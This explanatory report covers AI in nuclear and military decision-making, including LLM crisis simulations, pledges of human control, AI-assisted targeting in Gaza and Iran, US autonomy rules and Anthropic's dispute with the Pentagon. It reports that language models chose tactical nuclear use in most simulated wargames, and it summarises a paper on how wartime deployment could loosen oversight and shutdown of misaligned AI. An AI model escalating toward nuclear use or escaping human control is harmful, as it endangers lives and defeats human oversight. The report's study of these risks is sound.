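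Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports of this research that models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 percent of simulated crises. Payne's 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, a category that starts with alerts and posturing. Actual use was less common, though still frequent:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
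|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14%, both times through the accident rule |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a time limit, but in only 17 percent of its open-ended games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The models answered multiple-choice questions about what a state should do. The researchers varied the state and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers and a threat of nuclear use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

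Both experiments tested GPT-5.2, so a difference between models can't explain the gap between 64 percent and under 2 percent. The gap arises partly because a game offers many chances to choose nuclear use. A model that did so in 2 percent of decisions, independently each time, would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the opponents, the deadlines, the accidents and the rules for winning.

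The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Some of this variation comes from the settings, which let the models vary their answers at random. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested the effect of language, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

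#### Why these results are not forecasts

Payne's models acted as leaders, but a model in real use would probably advise one. His study has only 21 games, and its scenarios pushed the players towards conflict, with one leader described as tolerant of risk. Jensen and colleagues gave their models a single question with no chance to negotiate, consult allies or ask for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time.

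Neither experiment put the same scenarios to human experts. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a US–China crisis scenario without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Rivera and colleagues ran five models through a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions and found sudden, unpredictable escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their work.

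If a deadline, a country's name or a second attempt can change a model's advice, a staff officer who asks once and passes on the answer may be giving the leader advice that is close to random. The experiments support this worry, but they can't establish how often a real adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system often called the Dead Hand in the West, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to former Soviet officers and Western researchers, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. It would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, radiation and ground tremors, and check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch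 rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles.

A system meant to ensure retaliation can reduce the pressure to launch early, because a leader who is sure of retaliation has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But a false reading could satisfy the system's conditions when nobody senior is left, or within reach, to correct it.

Russian commanders have said that Perimeter still exists. It is uncertain whether it is always on or only in a crisis, how much Russia has modernised it, and whether it now uses machine learning; the original design needed only fixed rules. The most important uncertainty is whether the officers in the bunker must authorise a launch. Hruby and Miller report a wide belief that a human must do so, but no outsider can check this. They consider AI in an automated retaliatory launch highly risky and think states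 should avoid it.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a survey last reviewed in July 2026, lists similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. It lists none from North Korea or from Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

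| State | What it has said | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, jointly (2024) | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, advice and the choice of targets |
| United States (2026) | A human stays "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions | How much of the informing a machine may do |
| China (2025) | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and relevant weapons stay under human control | What counts as control |
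| Russia (2026) | Human judgment plays a "decisive role" | Which steps software may take; how Perimeter fits in |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Human political control at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use | Which uses of AI are acceptable |
| France (2022, recalled in 2026) | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Which actions are critical |
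| India (2026) | Decisions on nuclear weapons remain under human control | Everything before the decision |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | What "meaningful" requires |

These are political promises, which a government can change without breaking a treaty. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* reports that India repeated its position at the United Nations in October 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that states still don't agree on what terms such as "human in the loop" mean. Russia has objected to using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the law doesn't define it.

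American law goes a little further. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". A system that launched unless somebody stopped it would violate this principle, because it could launch without a person doing anything. But the provision is a statement of policy, and the principle doesn't name any particular system that it rules out. The principle also applies to carrying out a decision, not to the warning that led to it.

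The latest promise is the vaguest. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligent AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", and "major" is open to interpretation. In a joint declaration issued the day before Bessent spoke, China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints the full text.

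Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept wording that others propose. According to Pravda.Ru, none of them supported a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution in December 2025 that called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, because they found its language vague.

Lin doubts that states could verify a binding agreement. Satellites can count missile silos, but inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it runs, and a government could disguise that code. Leaders may keep the promise to let a human decide even without inspection, because few want to give away their most important power. They have no such reason to keep AI out of the warnings and advice they receive.

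## Why armed forces hand more decisions to AI

Leaders guard the decision to use nuclear weapons more closely than any other. In a conventional war, however, an armed force makes thousands of smaller decisions a day, and commanders have practical reasons to hand some of them to software. Jamming cuts weapons off from their operators, attacks arrive faster than people can judge them, one operator has to supervise many weapons, and each side expects its rivals to delegate too. The argument from delegation is that control of weapons could pass to AI as commanders hand over these decisions, without any AI disobeying an order or breaking into a network.

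### Four pressures on commanders

#### Jamming

A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive commands from its pilot. In Ukraine, terminal guidance lets such a drone finish its attack on a target the pilot has already marked. If the link fails before the pilot has found a target, the force can either accept the loss of the drone or let software choose the target.

Armed forces have other ways to deal with jamming, such as flying drones on fibre-optic cables or programming them to turn back when the link fails. Software that chooses targets may also not be good enough yet. Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian, as saying that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. But a commander who loses most of her drones to jamming may still want drones that can find some targets by themselves.

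#### Speed

If 30 attack drones approach a base at 50 metres per second and radar detects them 15 kilometres away, a single operator has five minutes before they arrive, or ten seconds per drone. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* calls automated air defence the closest precedent for AI in targeting, though such defences work only within narrow limits that people set beforehand.

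Time pressure is a good reason to automate defence against incoming weapons, but a much weaker reason to automate attacks on buildings, which will usually still be there the next day. Attackers do value speed, since an enemy that survives the first hours can move its launchers. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, who thinks AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders have to make decisions. In an attack, though, much of the time pressure comes from the commander's own plan, which she can change.

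#### Numbers

Drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants American forces to have quantity as well as quality. If each drone needs a crew of three, a thousand drones in the air need 3,000 people, so armed forces are looking for software that lets one person direct many drones.

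How many weapons one person can supervise depends mostly on whether they require decisions at the same time. Ten drones that each require one 30-second decision an hour take up five minutes of the supervisor's time. If all ten reach the target area together, the last one waits four and a half minutes for a decision, and its target may have driven away by then. A force could put more people on duty for such moments or send the drones in at intervals, but both reduce the advantage of having a swarm.

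#### Rivals

If only one side delegates decisions to AI, the side that keeps people in charge may lose. Each side then has a reason to delegate, even if both would prefer that neither did. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that the current American approach is to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

Armed forces hide their best systems and exaggerate others, so this pressure can lead a commander to give up control to match a weapon that doesn't work or doesn't exist. War on the Rocks disputes that less oversight brings an advantage. The article argues that good oversight makes an alliance stronger, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgments to leave to humans.

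### Whether delegation could save lives

Software doesn't panic or get tired, and it can compare more satellite pictures in an hour than an analyst can in a month. If it chooses targets more accurately than people do, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, compares AI in war with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers but cause more outrage when they kill someone.

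The available figures don't yet support this for recognising objects. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the American targeting software Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. Newer versions may do better, and an analyst using the software may do better than either alone.

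Better accuracy per strike may not reduce the total number of mistakes. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a day and four hit the wrong target. If software halves the error rate but lets the force carry out 1,000 strikes a day, 20 will hit the wrong target. The war might end sooner as a result, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Twenty targets in sixty seconds

If a targeting program proposes 20 targets and an officer has 60 seconds to approve them, she has three seconds for each. That is enough time to read a label such as "missile launcher, 93 percent" and glance at the picture beside it, but not to look at an older image of the same place or find out who else uses the building.

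Now suppose that one of the 20 targets is wrong and that a proper check takes a minute. She has time to check one target, and the chance that it is the wrong one is 1 in 20. If she approves the others unchecked, the wrong strike goes ahead 95 percent of the time. To check them all, she would need 20 minutes or 19 colleagues. She could refuse every target she hasn't checked, but then the force would get at most one strike a minute from a program it bought to get 20.

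An operator who presses the button 20 times has formally made every decision, but the decisions are only really hers if each answer depends on whether the target is right. For that, she needs evidence other than the program's own summary, enough time to examine it, and the freedom to refuse. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

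Three seconds can be enough. If the 20 objects are missiles skimming towards a ship across an empty sea, the officer may see at a glance that none of them is an airliner. She may also have made most of the decision earlier, for example by spending a week establishing that every launcher of a certain type in a certain valley is a legitimate target. She then needs the three seconds only to catch cases where the program misapplies that rule.

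### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming towards the crew. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

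The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that an aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

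On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system displayed a ballistic missile. A commander, who may have meant only to prepare for a launch, ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the event in his book *Army of None* (2018).

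A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 allied flights for each missile, even a very rare misclassification was likely to kill an allied crew eventually. The task force wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

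Distrusting the system would also have been risky, because the Patriots were credited with destroying the missiles they engaged. The software used fixed rules rather than a trained network, so the shootings are evidence about how people treat automation in general. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the final decision to fire, but most of their information came from the system they were supposed to check.

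### Experiments on following machine advice

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Half of them had a computer that pointed out events and recommended responses. It was usually right, but the researchers made it miss six events and give a wrong instruction on six others. The gauges were always correct. On the events the computer missed, students without it responded correctly 97 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for students with it. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

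In a more recent study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed participants a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or allies. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. An AI then agreed or disagreed at random. Across two experiments with 558 participants in total, people changed their minds in roughly 60 to 70 percent of the cases in which the AI disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

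These participants had seen each picture for less than a second and could not look again. If they were unsure what they had seen, they had some reason to take advice, even from a source whose reliability they didn't know. The students in the cockpit experiment didn't have that reason, since the correct reading was in front of them.

People's trust in AI varies with their experience of it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Training might therefore help, but a short course could make matters worse by giving people just enough knowledge to rely on AI too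 much.

None of the three experiments tested trained targeting officers with real lives at stake. Their results make it likely that such officers would trust AI too much, but the percentages don't predict how many wrong strikes would occur.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Israel has acknowledged some of its use of AI for targeting in Gaza. In November 2023 its armed forces described a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", which recommends targets for an analyst to check. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the armed forces, said in 2023 that such a system produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, whereas people had previously produced about 50 a year.

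The use of another system, Lavender, is disputed. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for a 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine. They said the software scored individual Palestinians on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 people. They also said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though a sample check had found the system wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

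The Israeli armed forces denied using AI to identify militants. They said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take a little over 200 hours, and about 3,700 of those people were marked by mistake. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, so neither 37,000 nor 3,700 is a count of deaths. Israel is known to have used software to propose targets faster than people could. The claim that human review was a formality rests on detailed anonymous testimony that no independent investigator has been able to check against the army's records.

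### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is one every 86 seconds on average, although staff had prepared many of the targets long before.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that the Maven software worked out which unit was best placed to strike a target and suggested how to attack and with which munitions, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven helped staff do much of the work on target lists in minutes instead of hours.

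The role of Claude, the language model inside Maven, is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources describe Claude as a tool that scans and summarises documents, and say that the military uses AI mostly to find moving or unknown targets. Fixed targets, such as military bases, come from lists that people have compiled over decades. The number of targets suggested is similar to the number hit, but they may not have been the same targets.

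Lyngaas reports that Hegseth told senators "AI is not making lethal decisions". Nobody has published evidence that a strike went ahead without a person's approval. But the Pentagon hasn't published how long people spent on each target or how many of Maven's suggestions they rejected. Those figures would show whether people were judging the targets themselves or just approving what Maven suggested.

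### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media said at least 168 children were killed.

#### What investigators found

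The Pentagon's investigation began in March. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary assessment had already found the United States at fault. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have released the full report by the start of December. Most of what is known about its findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

According to these officials, the school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as military. Satellite pictures showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.

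Several later checks could have caught the error. The order for an overwhelming opening attack left staff less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site, according to Zee News. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, also relied too heavily on Maven. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

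A UN fact-finding mission, which investigated separately, concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, failed to verify it properly, and acted recklessly. The finding concerns the people who ordered the strike. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, which does not contradict a finding of recklessness.

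#### What critics infer about AI

No published finding supports the assumption, which many critics made in the first days, that an AI had picked the school. Albergotti's sources said in March that human analysts had failed to update the target list, and that an internet search would have turned up the school. The later findings about over-reliance on Maven are consistent with their account, because trusting software to do a check it wasn't built for is also a human error.

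A more careful inference is that AI made this kind of mistake harder to catch. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, accepts that most of the blame has gone to human error but sees Minab as an example of the danger of acting quickly on faulty intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) emphasizes that the intelligence was outdated and argues that using it shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That criticism would apply with or without AI.

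It is unclear whether the school would have survived without Maven. Planners working by hand would have started from the same wrong database entry, and people have bombed the wrong building before because of old maps. But the work would have taken them hours instead of minutes, and in that time someone might have looked at a recent picture. The force might also have hit fewer targets that day.

AI might also have prevented the strike. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with these functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Central Command staff seem to have believed that Maven was already making this check before the strike. In effect, they had delegated it to software that did not do it, and nobody else did it either.

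### Why war might make risky deployment likelier

In the Minab case, American forces used software that did what its makers intended. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether war could also lead people to rely on misaligned AI, whose objectives differ from what people intended. They consider conflicts other than direct wars between great powers, such as civil wars, proxy wars and a great power's war against a smaller state. They propose three ways that such conflicts raise the risk of losing control of AI.

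- **Deployment.** A government that fears losing a war may put an AI system into service before anyone has tested it properly. This assumes that safety costs time or performance. War could also make commanders more cautious, because an unpredictable weapon may fail when they need it most.
- **Affordances**, meaning the information, permissions and powers people give an AI. A state that has lost officials and officers in a long war may let AI fill their jobs in intelligence or command. The risk could be much smaller if the AI helps the remaining people and they can still overrule it.
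- **Detection and mitigation.** Outsiders may not learn that an AI is misbehaving in a war zone, may be unable to tell whether the AI or a person caused the harm, and may have no safe way to reach the computers and shut them down. Many AI systems from different makers may also interact in ways nobody predicted. On the other hand, satellite pictures make war zones easier to observe than they used to be.

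Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and don't quantify it. There is little direct evidence of how conflict affects the loss of control, and they aren't sure that war adds much to the pressure that ordinary competition between AI developers already creates. All three hypotheses also require smaller states or armed groups to obtain AI capable enough to be dangerous in this way.

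Minab offers some support for the first two hypotheses, since haste and staff cuts accompanied heavier reliance on software. But it is a single case from a rich country with working institutions, while the hypothesis about affordances applies most strongly to fragile states in long wars. The case also provides no evidence on whether a misaligned AI would exploit such conditions, because Maven did not pursue an aim of its own.

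### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is creating an organisation to get more autonomous weapons into service. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He argued that the pace of war was changing faster than the process that supports it.

The Autonomous Warfare Command did not yet exist in early December 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November from Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command. The team was to send instructions to the armed forces by 4 December, discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the month, and have a commander nominated by 7 January 2027. The command is supposed to begin work by 1 October 2027.

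The new combatant command's legal basis is not settled. Vincent writes that such a command must be authorised in law. The National Law Review says that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. It adds that the Senate must confirm the commander. A Senate committee has proposed its own version, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which would have more limited purchasing powers. The memo says that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

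Under the memo, the command's mission is to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The memo does not authorize software to fire weapons, and many unmanned systems carry only supplies or cameras. But if the command succeeds, American forces will have far more drones for each operator, and commanders will be under more pressure to hand decisions to AI. The Army has already ordered faster work on "autonomous fires", which would include artillery or missiles, for service by the 2028 fiscal year. It is not yet clear how much time a person will have to approve each target.

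## Rules on human decisions in the use of weapons

The law of war requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to take feasible precautions before an attack. It doesn't specify how long a person must look at a target or whether a person must approve each shot. Armed forces settle those questions in their own rules, and the United States has published more of its rules than most countries have.

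### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government called it a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies between weapons and situations.

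People can exercise this judgment well before the shot. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a road for half an hour and attack any rocket launcher it finds. She has judged that only the enemy will use the road during that time and that the drone recognises launchers well enough. That may satisfy the directive, even though nobody sees the launcher before the drone hits it. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It also doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and it explains how to get one approved.

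Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has to pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or request more operator input. Operators need clear information about the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If engineers change the software, testers have to check that the safety features still work. The directive allows some risk, since it calls for reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still achieves its mission.

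#### Senior review

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the head of acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't behave as intended.

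A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This rule is hard to apply to a recognition network that engineers retrain often. Training the network to recognise a new type of vehicle as a target would probably require a review, but adding pictures of the same vehicles in snow might not. Either change could introduce new errors.

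Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode, such as a missile fired at one chosen frigate.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. They may select only objects as targets, not people. The Phalanx gun and the Patriot system appear to fit this description.
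- Operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft, again by attacking only objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a radio jammer.

Defensive weapons covered by the exemption still need testing and a legal review. The exemption makes sense when missiles are seconds away, but the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that a defensive weapon can also kill friendly forces.

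The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's testing requirements, although a force in a hurry may also test less thoroughly.

#### What the directive leaves out

The directive doesn't apply to mines, unarmed platforms or autonomous cyber capabilities. An AI agent that attacks enemy computer networks is therefore outside it.

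It is also hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review. The public doesn't know what share of them officials approved.

### The changes of 2026

#### The targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the US military approved a revised targeting doctrine that discusses the prospect of AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Bloomberg had seen the document, which is unclassified but hasn't been released by the Pentagon. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

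Whether a person starts each attack or only monitors attacks that the AI starts matters most when that person doesn't respond. If her radio fails, an attack that needs her order doesn't happen, but an attack that the AI has started goes ahead because she can't stop it.

The passage about AI that initiates actions is in a chapter on the future of targeting, so it doesn't put any such weapon into service. It also doesn't clearly go beyond the directive, which already allows operator-supervised autonomous weapons. It is new for official doctrine to treat AI-initiated action as a likely direction for targeting as a whole. AP reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has also said he can see a future in which AI determines what to hit. He added that people would need confidence that the AI will be violent only where they intend.

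Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use. It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't provide them.

#### The June memorandum

Those guidelines could come from a new version of the directive. On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of it.

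The memorandum tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires their AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. This requirement is more useful while a drone is still in the air than after a strike, unless "corrective action" includes preventing later mistakes.

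The memorandum requires the new directive to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals, but it doesn't repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The definition could be read as barring software from ever holding release authority, but it doesn't settle how much a commander may delegate to software. A commander who lets software choose targets within limits she has set could argue that she still holds the authority and has only used a tool.

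#### Gallego's objections

In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks. He worried that weaker safeguards would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The US could also lose its bases in an allied country, or the right to fly over it, after an accident there. Gallego argued that this gives enemies a reason to cause such accidents by manipulating weapons that the US fielded in a hurry.

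He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June.

Gallego objected to a text that nobody outside the Pentagon had seen, and the memorandum doesn't require the Pentagon to drop any particular safeguard. His point about manipulation is still a good one, because a decoy that makes an American drone hit an ally's police station could help the enemy more than one that only wastes the drone.

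#### The missing directive

By 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive had appeared in public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the text without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The defence policy act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members would probably know about a new version before the public.

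Meanwhile, the department is going ahead with its plans for autonomous weapons, including the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reported new deadlines for the command on 2 December. These plans fall under the 2023 text unless an unannounced replacement is already in force.

#### Congress

Congress could write rules into law that a defence secretary couldn't change alone. It would usually do so through the annual defence policy bill. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter on defence technology, the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate's version had stalled before a floor vote, and one analyst expected the bill to slip into early 2027. Both versions deal with AI.

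The Democrats won both chambers in November. The newsletter quotes a former congressional investigator who expects the new majority to examine AI and drone policy. The majority may have more influence through the budget. A spending bill that included nearly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office, will probably fail once the new Congress meets in January. A smaller budget would slow purchases of autonomous weapons but wouldn't change the rules for using them.

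### Whether projects follow the rules

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published the survey of ten Pentagon AI projects that KJZZ reported on. Six officials had identified operational risks in their projects. Four said their requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether monitoring would continue after deployment.

The directive requires AI in weapons to meet the same ethical principles. One is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The directive also calls for monitoring after a weapon enters service, so it is a bad sign if an official doesn't know whether anyone will do it, even if someone else on the project has a plan.

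Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common these gaps are. If the office picked the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 percent. If it chose them some other way, even that range doesn't apply. The officials were also describing their own projects, so they had a reason to make the projects look better than they were.

The survey is better evidence that having the tenets doesn't ensure that projects follow them. According to their own officials, at least four projects had requirements that were inconsistent with the tenets. Some of the ten projects may have nothing to do with weapons, so the survey doesn't show that a weapon entered service in breach of the directive.

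### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that makes an AI model can also set rules for its use. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military wouldn't use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. AP reports that Hegseth insisted the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Since the directive permits autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" could include using Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

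Anthropic's objection was partly about the state of the technology. According to NDTV, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company wants humans to make the final decision to use force.

The government responded on 27 February and 3 March. Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). AP describes such a designation as protection against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

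#### Two courts, two results

The government had made the designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California court ruled that one designation was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

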